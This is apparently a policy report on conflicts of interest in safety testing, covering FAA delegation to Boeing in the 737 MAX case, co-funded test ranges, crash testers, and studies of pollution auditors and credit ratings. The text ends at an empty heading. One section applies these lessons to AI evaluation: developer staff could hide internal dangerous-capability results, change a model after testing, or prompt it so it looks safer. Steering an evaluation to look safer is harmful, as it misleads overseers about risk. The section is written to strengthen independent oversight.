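The FAA's test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, since the change affected their flight tests, but they did not tell the office that oversaw Boeing or the group that set pilot training. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training group for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

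Boeing says it told regulators about the wider operating range many times. This may be true, but the joint review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents, which is where an FAA engineer would have looked.

The joint review believed that FAA specialists with all the details would probably have required a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser, and that writing it would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 such papers for the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. The reviewers had hindsight, but a specialist could have found this danger from the design alone.

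### Delegation and the other causes

One way to separate the causes is to ask what would have changed if FAA employees had done all the work of Boeing's designees.

They would probably have passed on more warnings. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee identified four designees who knew about this test and found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. The FAA also did not hear that a designee had asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS, or that a designee had questioned its repeated activation in 2016. Boeing concluded that MCAS did not break any real requirement and made minor adjustments after the second question.

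Delegation is supposed to provide expertise, and these designees had enough to see the danger. But the rules did not require them to report their concerns, and some may have believed colleagues had dealt with the matter. In June 2016 an adviser in the unit asked what MCAS would do with faulty sensor data. A colleague replied, wrongly, that it would shut down immediately.

Replacing the designees with FAA employees would not have stopped Boeing from withholding information, because those employees would still have needed Boeing to tell them about its simulator tests and design changes. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022.

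Boeing would have had the same commercial reasons to hurry even without delegation. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, because this saved airlines money and made the aircraft easier to sell. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. Delegation exposed the people making safety findings to this pressure, because they also worked for Boeing, but the company's designers would have felt it anyway.

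Other failures occurred within the FAA itself, where offices did not share what they knew and managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. The House committee describes two such cases, involving the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on Boeing's larger 787. A federal engineer whose manager overrules an objection may have no more influence than a company designee.

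*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The MAX was legally a variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so reviewers concentrated on what had changed and could miss how a change affected the rest of the aircraft or its crew.

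The House committee's report blamed the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The accusation has more evidence behind it than many claims of capture, because Boeing employees wrote that they wanted less scrutiny and FAA managers overruled specialists in Boeing's favour. It is harder to show that Boeing caused the broader growth of delegation, since the FAA also wanted to save staff time and a 2012 law had required it to work with industry on certification.

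### Surveys of undue pressure

The FAA had reason to worry about the independence of Boeing's designees before it certified the MAX. In December 2015, Boeing agreed to pay an initial $12 million to settle 13 FAA investigations. Under the settlement, the two most senior people in the designee unit had to stop advocating for Boeing.

Boeing surveyed its designees in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee wrote in one passage that the 39% had "experienced" undue pressure and in another that they perceived "potential" undue pressure, which could include pressure they only expected.

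The percentages also leave out designees who did not reply. If half of the 1,500 had replied and none of the others felt any pressure, the true share would be about 20%, or roughly 290 people. That would still be a serious problem, because designees' job is to say no to their employer when necessary. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

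The FAA did its own, much smaller survey in 2021, interviewing 32 of Boeing's designees. About 35% described pressure or other obstacles to working independently. Even if the FAA had chosen them at random, the true figure for the whole unit could plausibly have been from 20% to 52%. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the joint review had also found signs of "undue pressures" on designees.

Many FAA employees felt similar pressure. Between October 2019 and February 2020, a contractor surveyed all 7,147 people in the agency's aviation safety organisation, and 1,814 (about 25%) replied. About 43% thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% thought outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. But 71% of all respondents said their immediate manager supported safety. Unhappy employees may have been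 more likely to reply.

None of these surveys compared respondents' answers with their technical findings. They are good evidence that many designees and regulators felt pressure, but they cannot show how often that pressure led anyone to approve something unsafe.

### The 2020 law and the expert panel

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The main changes to delegation were:

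- The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit.
- Designees may speak to FAA staff directly, and supervisors at companies that build large aircraft may not interfere with their work.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

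The disclosure rule is the most important of these rules for a case like MCAS, because it would help federal reviewers as well as designees. The last rule could have required the FAA itself to examine the four-second assumption. But manufacturers still employ and pay the designees.

The FAA has also changed how it supervises delegation. It set up its ODA office in 2019 and had it report directly to the head of aviation safety from April 2021 (FAA, *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*). The agency drafted a policy on companies that interfere with designees (Department of Transportation, *National Policy Regarding Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference With Unit Members*). In March 2026 it issued a notice on ethics training for designees (FAA, *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Ethics Training for Unit Members*, 2026). Training may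 help designees recognise undue pressure, but it does little for those who already recognise it and are afraid to report it.

The 2020 law also required a panel of experts to examine safety at companies with delegated authority. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, interviewed over 250 people, and reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the designee unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against its members. The law had forbidden interference, but managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions on pay and on whom to lay off first.

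In its 2021 audit, the inspector general doubted whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit, and made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The accident came from faulty assembly, so it provides little evidence about the new rules for approving designs. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, a statement from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, describes a later audit by the inspector general that found continuing weaknesses in how the FAA identified and resolved production problems.

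### Boeing regains its authority over finished aircraft

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. It returned part of this authority in September 2025, when Boeing and FAA inspectors began making the final checks and issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying all its MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes this as the result of an eight-month safety review. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA said its inspectors and Boeing's had reached similar findings while alternating weeks. Government inspectors will remain in the factories and can spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The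 FAA has also raised Boeing's monthly limit on MAX production from 38 after the 2024 accident to 47 by the summer of 2026.

The similar findings are encouraging but come from a weak test, because Boeing and the FAA inspected different aircraft and Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own. Rechecking aircraft that Boeing had already passed would be more convincing, and the FAA could still do this now that Boeing does the final checks every week.

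The decision also has little to do with the kind of failure that caused the two crashes. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design, and the fault in MCAS was in the design. A perfect factory inspection of the Lion Air aircraft would have shown that Boeing had installed MCAS as intended.

The FAA is moving further towards delegating to organisations. In late 2025 it released new ODA procedures that will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favour of authorised companies. The agency says managing organisations is more efficient, according to *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) by NATA, a trade group for aviation businesses. It is probably right about efficiency, but the FAA had more influence over its earlier designees because it supervised those individuals directly.

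### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to an excellent safety record. In August 2018, two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA said deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline from 2010 to 2018. Manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work throughout this period, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

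This record makes it hard to argue that delegation is generally reckless. But better pilot training, cockpit warning systems, engines and air traffic control also made flying safer, so the record does not show how much delegation contributed. It also excludes the MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines abroad. And because accidents are so rare, worse certification might not show up in the figures for years.

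Manufacturers also know their aircraft better than anyone else, and regulators in other countries use manufacturers' employees in similar ways. A federal engineer new to MCAS would have needed Boeing's help to understand it.

Ending delegation would also be expensive. In March 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. That is more people than its entire aviation safety organisation employed at the time. The FAA would have to recruit many of the new employees from the manufacturers, which might leave the companies with fewer people to find faults.

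Elwell's estimate is a good argument against abolishing delegation but a weaker one against reducing it. The FAA can keep control of software that can move the tail without inspecting every seat and cabin light. If it took back a tenth of the work at the same average cost, it would need about 1,000 people and $180 million. The cost could be higher because the most important findings also need the most experienced engineers.

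### The duty to promote aviation

The 1958 law that created the FAA required it to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics argued that the FAA had been too lenient with the fast-growing airline. Later that year, Congress removed the agency's duty to promote the industry.

The change was partly symbolic. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text said they meant it to address the public's perception of a conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or functions. The law still requires the agency to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. In an article that the House committee quotes, the aviation lawyer Ronnie Gipson called the process for approving changes to existing designs a remnant of the old dual mandate.

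More than two decades after the FAA's legal mission was changed in 1996, many of its employees told the agency's contractor in a survey that senior leaders were too concerned with the industry's business goals. No comparable survey from before 1996 exists, so it is unclear whether things had improved. But the FAA had come to depend more on manufacturers for staff and information since then, and changing its mission did nothing to reduce that dependence.

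### When AI developers supply the tests

AI developers can supply a public evaluator with staff and tools, much as Boeing supplies the FAA with designees. A developer might lend its testing software, suggest dangerous tasks to test, or send engineers to run the model. Its employees may then decide which tools the model can use during the test and which strange results to investigate.

AI testing could produce a case much like the ten-second simulator test. A developer's staff may know that a model succeeded at a dangerous task in an internal trial, while the public evaluator saw it fail. Unless they are required to report this, they can stay silent without breaking a rule, as Boeing's designees did.

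AI models can also change after a test, as MCAS did. An evaluator might find in June that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack. If in August the developer gives the model better tools and more time to work, that result may no longer apply. The evaluator and every colleague who relies on the first result need to know about the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about the new version of MCAS, but this did not help the people deciding what to put in the manual.

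A developer can influence a test even when a government agency runs it. In December 2020, Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests before the MAX returned to service. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, a question that Boeing's 2012 test had raised. An AI developer that advises a government evaluator on how to prompt its model could similarly make the model look safer, perhaps without meaning to.

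AI evaluators have less power than the FAA to deal with these problems. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and its designees have legal duties to it. CAISI relies on voluntary access, and an engineer on loan from a developer has only the duties to CAISI that their agreement specifies. But repeating an AI test is far cheaper than repeating a programme of flight tests. An evaluator that keeps access to the exact version it tested could have a second team rerun a sample of the developer's tests with different tools, often within days. This would take far fewer people than the FAA would need to replace Boeing's designees.

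## Test ranges shared by government and industry

A test range usually rents out a place that few companies could build for themselves, such as a mock town for driverless cars or a block of airspace for drones. Customers test their products there and draw their own conclusions, whereas drug regulators and aviation authorities decide whether a company may sell a product. The range's owner may badly need the rent, but this can't bias the range's assessment of a product if nobody at the range assesses it.

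The conflict of interest becomes serious when an operator that rents out a test track also vouches for the vehicles tested there, or when a regulator relies on the operator's measurements. Some American ranges do this kind of work, and governments and companies often share the cost of running them.

### Two proving grounds in Michigan

Mcity, a mock town at the University of Michigan for testing connected and driverless vehicles, opened in July 2015. The university and the state's transport department spent about $10 million on it, according to I-Connect007's *U-M opens Mcity Test Environment for Connected and Driverless Vehicles*. The state contributed $3 million, according to The Truth About Cars' *Michigan to Stay Ahead of Silicon Valley With "Mcity"* (2015). Companies were the main funders of the work that followed. Fifteen of them, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota, joined a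 "Leadership Circle" at $1 million each over three years, and 33 "affiliates" pledged $150,000 each. These commitments total nearly $20 million, about twice the cost of the track.

Leadership Circle members help set Mcity's strategy and choose which research it funds, according to Mcity (2021). Affiliates do neither, and they receive research results and new data later. Both groups get preferential access to the track and pay less to rent it. Leadership Circle members also get opportunities to "educate government officials" about new transport technology.

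A carmaker with these rights can help decide which studies take place, though it cannot change their findings. If every carmaker in the group used the same weak sensor, none would have much reason to propose research on it. The group's insurers and telephone companies reduce this risk, because they would have less to lose from such a study.

University researchers publish some of what they learn from this work, including in white papers and more than 70 datasets. But Mcity's description of members' rights includes no duty to publish the results of tests a company runs for itself on the track, so a company whose car hits a dummy pedestrian can probably keep that result private.

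Mcity's income from members has shrunk. It had 16 Leadership Circle members and 52 affiliates from 2015 to 2018, according to its director, Henry Liu, but only 9 and 17 from 2021 to 2024. If members paid the original rates throughout, their contributions fell from about $23.8 million to $11.6 million per three-year term. By December 2024 Mcity had 15 member companies and had started basing fees on company revenue.

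Public money more than filled the gap. Liu puts Mcity's federal research funding at over $50 million in three years, more than four times the estimated contributions from members. Member companies can still advise on some publicly funded work because, according to Mcity, they can serve on the technology advisory board of a federally funded transport research centre that Liu also directs. Mcity was able to attract this money partly because it belongs to a large research university. A stand-alone test site that lost half its members might have had to offer the remaining ones better terms.

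The American Center for Mobility, a larger proving ground on the site of a wartime bomber factory near Ann Arbor, also raised money from companies for construction. Mcity expected the state to provide $20 million. In the summer of 2017, the center had $91 million of the estimated $110 million it needed, WardsAuto reported. Toyota gave $5 million in return for access to the test areas and a seat on the industry advisory board, according to Xconomy's *With $5M Investment, Toyota Is First Auto Co. to Back Mobility Center*. Hyundai gave another $5 million, bringing the total to $101 million, the center announced. The two carmakers had supplied about a tenth of that total.

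An advisory seat gives a company less power than a vote on the governing board. The founding directors named in DBusiness' *American Center for Mobility Names CEO, Forms Board* came from a business leaders' group, a local economic development body and the university, and none of them worked for a carmaker. But the center planned to do more than rent out its track, and DBusiness described the center's focus as "testing, verification and certification". If the center certified a Toyota, it would be judging a product of a company that had helped pay for the track and advised the people who ran it.

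In June 2021, Mcity demonstrated the Mcity ABC Test, a possible method for proving that an automated vehicle is safe before it goes on public roads. Carmakers know a lot about how such vehicles fail, so their advice could improve the test. But they would also benefit from a test that their own cars could pass, and Mcity's leading members help choose the research it funds. A regulator that adopted the method would need people without such ties to examine the pass mark.

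### Drone sites that live on their customers

The FAA has designated nine drone test sites, including two that the U.S. Department of Transportation announced in January 2026. Public bodies such as state universities run them. Companies pay to fly there in ways the FAA does not routinely allow, for example beyond the pilot's sight.

The FAA gave the sites a status that customers value but no operating budget. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the sites relied on user fees, state funds, federal research grants and commercial investment. Instead of using the sites, customers could ask the FAA for their own permission or go to a military airport or university that already had permission.

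Demand for the test sites was unstable. The sites logged 6,008 test flights in 2016 but only 2,788 in 2018, after a new rule let companies fly small drones in many places without individual permission. In North Dakota the number fell from 1,595 to 199. The sites lost less business than these figures suggest, because they did not have to log flights under the new rule and some said their remaining projects were larger. Even so, representatives of most sites told GAO that finding enough money to develop and attract customers was still a major challenge.

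Some of the customers were public bodies, and several sites said that NASA contracts had been their largest source of revenue. Such a site depends heavily on its customer, but that customer does not sell drones.

Federal money now also supports commercial projects. According to *Unmanned Aircraft System Test Ranges*, PolicyRisk's copy of the current law, Congress made $6 million a year available for fiscal 2025 to 2028 to match company spending on demonstrations of important technology at the sites. The FAA must divide the money evenly, or about $667,000 a year for each of nine sites.

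This subsidy could make a site more dependent on companies, because the site receives it only when a company signs a contract. If a company puts $300,000 into a project and the FAA matches it, the site could lose up to $600,000 of work when that company leaves. A grant for fixed costs would make the site less dependent. However, the matching scheme does make results more public, because the FAA posts final reports from these projects online (FAA, *UAS Broad Agency Announcement Program*).

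The sites also help customers persuade the regulator. Their services include preparing requests for exemptions and developing "safety cases", according to the FAA's *UAS Test Site Program*. A safety case sets out the dangers of a planned flight and the evidence that the operator can control them. One insurance company worked with the Virginia site for over a year on a plan to inspect damaged houses by drone. They ran dozens of experiments to learn, for example, what would happen if the drone lost power over a house. In November 2018 the FAA let the company fly drones over people and beyond the pilot's sight in sparsely populated areas.

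The test site worked for the applicant, and the FAA made the decision. This division is sensible as long as the FAA treats the evidence as the applicant's own and has enough engineers to question it. A public university's help in writing a safety case does not make the safety case an independent check.

### What the regulator learned from 15,000 flights

Congress wanted the drone test sites to help the FAA write rules and to help companies develop products. From 2015 to 2018 the sites reported about 15,000 flights to an FAA database, with details such as each flight's length and any accidents. GAO found that the FAA had used data from the sites directly in only a few cases and had no plan for analysing the database. The data the FAA used from one site to develop a noise standard came from a separate research project.

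Part of the problem was that customers had paid for the research. FAA officials told GAO that a federal law on agency spending barred them from directing the sites' research or obtaining research data without paying for it. They could demand only the operating and safety data required as a condition of permission to fly. A company that pays for a test can therefore limit what the regulator learns from it, even if the site's engineers report everything honestly to the company.

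The FAA was also reluctant to tell the public more because officials worried about revealing customers' proprietary data and seeming to promote the designated sites. Yet all seven sites, and 13 of the 18 users GAO interviewed, said that public information about the research was limited. GAO did not choose those users at random. They wanted better information about the research in general, and might have objected to publishing details of their own crashes.

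The FAA responded in 2020 with a better website and a plan for analysing the data, and GAO marked both of its recommendations as implemented. The new website explained the sites' purpose and areas of research, which helps a company choose a site but does not show which drones failed.

Current law requires a site to protect its customers' proprietary technology and sensitive data, keep detailed records of every activity, and show the originals to the FAA on request. The FAA can therefore look for failures that a customer would prefer to hide, but competitors and people living under the flight path cannot. If a developer gave an AI regulator favourable results from a co-funded site, a similar right would let the regulator check how many other tests the developer ran there.

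GAO studied how the FAA managed the drone test sites and used their data, but did not check whether the test results were accurate. No published study appears to have measured bias at these sites or at the two Michigan proving grounds. The evidence from these facilities covers incentives, confidentiality and reliance on customers.

### What a military range may charge

The US military owns many of the country's largest test sites, including missile ranges and wind tunnels. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2016) describes the main group of these sites as a national asset that exists primarily for the department's own tests but is also open to outsiders with a valid need. Even the department's own programmes use their budgets to pay the ranges for tests.

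Most of a range's costs stay the same however many tests it runs. Suppose a range spends $50 million a year on land, radar and permanent staff, and each test adds $100,000 for fuel, targets and overtime. To recover all its costs from 100 tests a year, the range must charge $600,000 per test. If that price leads managers to cancel 20 tests, the charge for each of the other 80 rises to $725,000, which gives their managers a stronger reason to cancel too.

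The manager of a weapons programme already has reasons to avoid testing, since a test takes time and may reveal a fault that delays the weapon. A high price for testing adds another reason that is easy to defend in a budget meeting.

Officials have worried both that the ranges charge users too little and that they charge too much. The Department of Defense's *User Charges and Resource Management at Major Range and Test Facilities*, based on an audit in 1988 and 1989, examined whether the ranges had charged users for all applicable costs. By 2002 the main concern in Congress was that high charges discouraged testing. A Senate bill that year included a section on moving testing funds from individual programmes' accounts to infrastructure accounts.

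Congress's *Bob Stump National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* (2002) set the Pentagon a related rule as a goal for fiscal 2006. Appropriations would cover the ranges' overhead, and a defence programme would pay no more than the direct cost of its own test. In the example above, each programme would pay $100,000 however many others used the range. More recently, the National Academies described Army programme managers reimbursing test commands for costs directly related to their tests, which fits this rule.

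The rule works only if Congress and the Pentagon provide the overhead money. Under current law, in the U.S. Code's *Department of Defense Test Resource Management Center*, a central office reviews the testing budgets that the armed services propose and certifies whether they are adequate. The office must also approve significant changes such as closing a facility. Until December 2021, the defence secretary had to tell Congress about budgets that the office would not certify. Without that requirement, Congress is less likely to learn that a range is underfunded.

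Commercial users can face higher charges. A company must pay all the direct costs of its test, according to PolicyRisk's *Use of Test and Evaluation Installations by Commercial Entities*, a summary of the law as of September 2026. The Pentagon may also charge for indirect costs, such as a share of overhead, and can stop a commercial test that would endanger public safety, property or national security.

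Congress adopted direct-cost pricing to encourage testing, but the rule also affects the tester's independence. A range that charges only direct costs loses almost no money when a customer leaves, because the expense of serving that customer ends too. As with pooled payment, even a small chance of being caught would then make honest reporting in the range's interest. Some pressure to keep customers remains, since a range with few users may look unnecessary when the next budget is due, and staff whose wages count as direct costs may still fear for their jobs.

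Pricing cannot remove the military's interest in the test results, because the same armed service may want the weapon, run the range and employ the testers. Congress dealt with that problem separately in 1983, when it created an office that oversees operational testing and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

The EU's AI testing facilities could not simply copy the military's prices, because EU law limits subsidies to companies. But a government could adopt one half of the American rule without the other. It could pay an AI site's fixed costs, charge large companies the market price, and take the surplus for the treasury so that the site gained nothing from extra clients.

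### Crash testers that publish their verdicts

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation, crashes cars and rates how well they protect people. Car insurers fund it. They pay for injuries and damage after a crash, so they save money when people drive safer cars and have little reason to hide a failure. Their financial interest might still lead them to favour a safety feature that reduces claims even if it costs drivers more than it saves.

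IIHS usually buys its cars from dealers, so a carmaker cannot send it a specially strengthened one. When a carmaker wants a test the institute had not planned, it reimburses the institute for the car. Carmakers also run some tests themselves and submit the measurements and video for IIHS engineers to review. The institute repeats some of these tests as a back-check. It publishes its ratings, from "good" to "poor", free online.

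Euro NCAP has rated the safety of cars in Europe since 1997. Its members include several governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and an insurers' research centre. Members pay for tests of some models, and carmakers can pay for tests of their own. Euro NCAP buys cars anonymously from dealers or, if a model is not yet on sale, picks them from the production line. It publishes a rating of up to five stars regardless of who paid for the test.

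A carmaker that pays Euro NCAP can influence which models are tested and when, and will probably volunteer the ones it expects to do well. The carmaker has far less influence over the rating, because Euro NCAP writes the test, picks the individual car and publishes the result. In December 2017 Euro NCAP gave no stars to the Fiat Punto, a model from 2005. In 2021, under stricter rules, it also gave none to the Renault Zoe, which had received five stars in 2013.

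| | Main source of money | Who pays for a test | Who can publish a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity | The university, the state, members and federal grants | Members and other users | Researchers for Mcity's own studies, and usually the customer for private tests |
| Drone test sites | Customers, states and research grants | Companies and public agencies, sometimes with FAA matching funds | Usually the customer, but the FAA for projects it matches |
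| Military ranges | The defence budget | The programme or company using the range | Mainly the military for its own tests |
| IIHS | Car insurers | IIHS, with carmakers paying for cars they ask it to test | IIHS |
| Euro NCAP | Members and carmakers | The member or carmaker that sponsors the test | Euro NCAP |

The zero-star ratings show that Euro NCAP will publish a very bad result for a large manufacturer. They reveal less about borderline cases, where a slightly generous reading could give a car an extra star. Researchers could compare the ratings of cars whose tests were funded by the manufacturer with those of cars whose tests were funded by Euro NCAP's members, but they would have to account for carmakers volunteering their better models. No such study appears to exist.

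Because carmakers do not control IIHS's budget, it can also investigate how they have prepared for its tests. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened many of their cars. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a "good" rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn a "good" rating on the passenger's side.

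An AI evaluator could check for the same kind of preparation by changing its questions after developers have seen the old ones. It could also use an ordinary customer account to test a released model, much as crash testers buy the cars they test. This would not work before release, when only the developer can supply the model. Even after release, the developer can change the model overnight, whereas a car stays much as it was when the tester bought it.

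## Studies of who pays and chooses the inspector

Evidence of actual bias is missing for the AI facilities and test ranges, but it exists for some other inspectors. Economists have compared the verdicts that pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and car-testing garages gave under different arrangements.

A client who pays an inspector usually chooses the inspector too, so it is hard to tell whether the payment or the choice causes leniency. These studies partly separate the two.

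### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit a plant in three seasons, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, but the board recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate.

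In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, then roughly $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. With fees this low, some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

Together with the board, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants into a treatment group at random and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment group they made four changes:

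1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

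Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect it. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same technology as the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and other particles in chimney gas, and they placed 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had been aiming just under the limit to save money, the back-check readings would have clustered there too. The auditors were apparently inventing numbers that looked legal without looking too good.

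Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some misreporting continued at plants under the new arrangement, where auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit and the back-checks found 14% there.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also raised the estimate. The estimate falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues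 had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### What the experiment can separate

Plants were assigned to the treatment group at random, so the two groups should have been alike on average in everything else that mattered, including their owners' honesty. The available records from before the experiment were similar for both groups. A large difference afterwards is therefore strong evidence that the new arrangement caused it. Without random assignment, owners of clean plants might have chosen strict auditors because they had nothing to fear, which would have made it look as if strict auditors made plants cleaner.

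Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, readings at plants in the treatment group were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The same firms could evidently take proper readings when the terms of their work changed, so lack of skill can't explain the difference, and training alone would probably have achieved little.

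The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the results, because every treatment plant received all four. To test every combination, the researchers would have needed 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few per group for reliable results. Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to fail by themselves. A fixed fee does little good if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and without back-checks an auditor could take higher pay without reporting more honestly.

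Two findings make it likely that checks and rewards mattered in addition to who paid. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported at plants in the treatment group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a surprise back-check. This evidence is weaker than the main result because neither change was randomly assigned.

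In the first year the researchers set no penalty for failing a back-check, yet auditors reported more pollution at plants in the treatment group from the start. This fits the earlier model, in which even a small risk of exposure is enough to keep the tester honest once the client cannot dismiss them. The higher fee may also have helped, since it gave auditors more to lose.

The researchers raised the money in the central pool for the study, and the plants did not pay into it. The experiment therefore does not show whether an industry would keep supporting a fund whose auditors reported unfavorable findings. It also lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors had it run longer.

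India has since adopted one part of the package, random assignment, nationwide. The government announced environmental audit rules on 29 August 2025 that assign auditors to projects at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need pooled fees and repeat audits. If companies keep paying their auditors directly, India will be trying random assignment without pooled fees, which could help show how much each measure contributes.

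### Credit ratings after issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors accept lower interest on highly rated bonds, so the companies that issue bonds want high ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, so for about four years issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other to rate the same bonds.

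Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the gap disappeared. The increase reduced the interest on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

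Moody's ratings serve as the control group. If companies had become safer after 1974, both agencies' ratings should have risen. However, S&P might have changed something else at about the same time, such as its method for judging debt. Jiang and colleagues therefore checked which S&P ratings had risen, and found increases only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A new method could explain this only if it happened to favour the same bonds.

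*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same switch. An issuer that hires an agency may show it private information, so the rating could rise because the agency knows more. The paper reports that agencies paid by issuers began to predict defaults better and earlier than agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits.

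Both accounts could be partly right. Private information may have made ratings more accurate on average while fees pushed some too high. Knowing which ratings rose does not show how much each contributed, because a company with weak credit gains the most from a generous rating and may also have the most to explain in private. The researchers in Gujarat could measure the correct value a week later, but nobody could do that for a credit rating. They had to wait to see which companies defaulted, and even a company that deserved its high rating can default through bad luck.

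More direct evidence of bias comes from the years around the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one rating agency, where an internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team more involved in winning business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

AI testers face a similar trade-off, because close ties to developers can make their reports better informed but less independent.

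### Garages that compete for drivers

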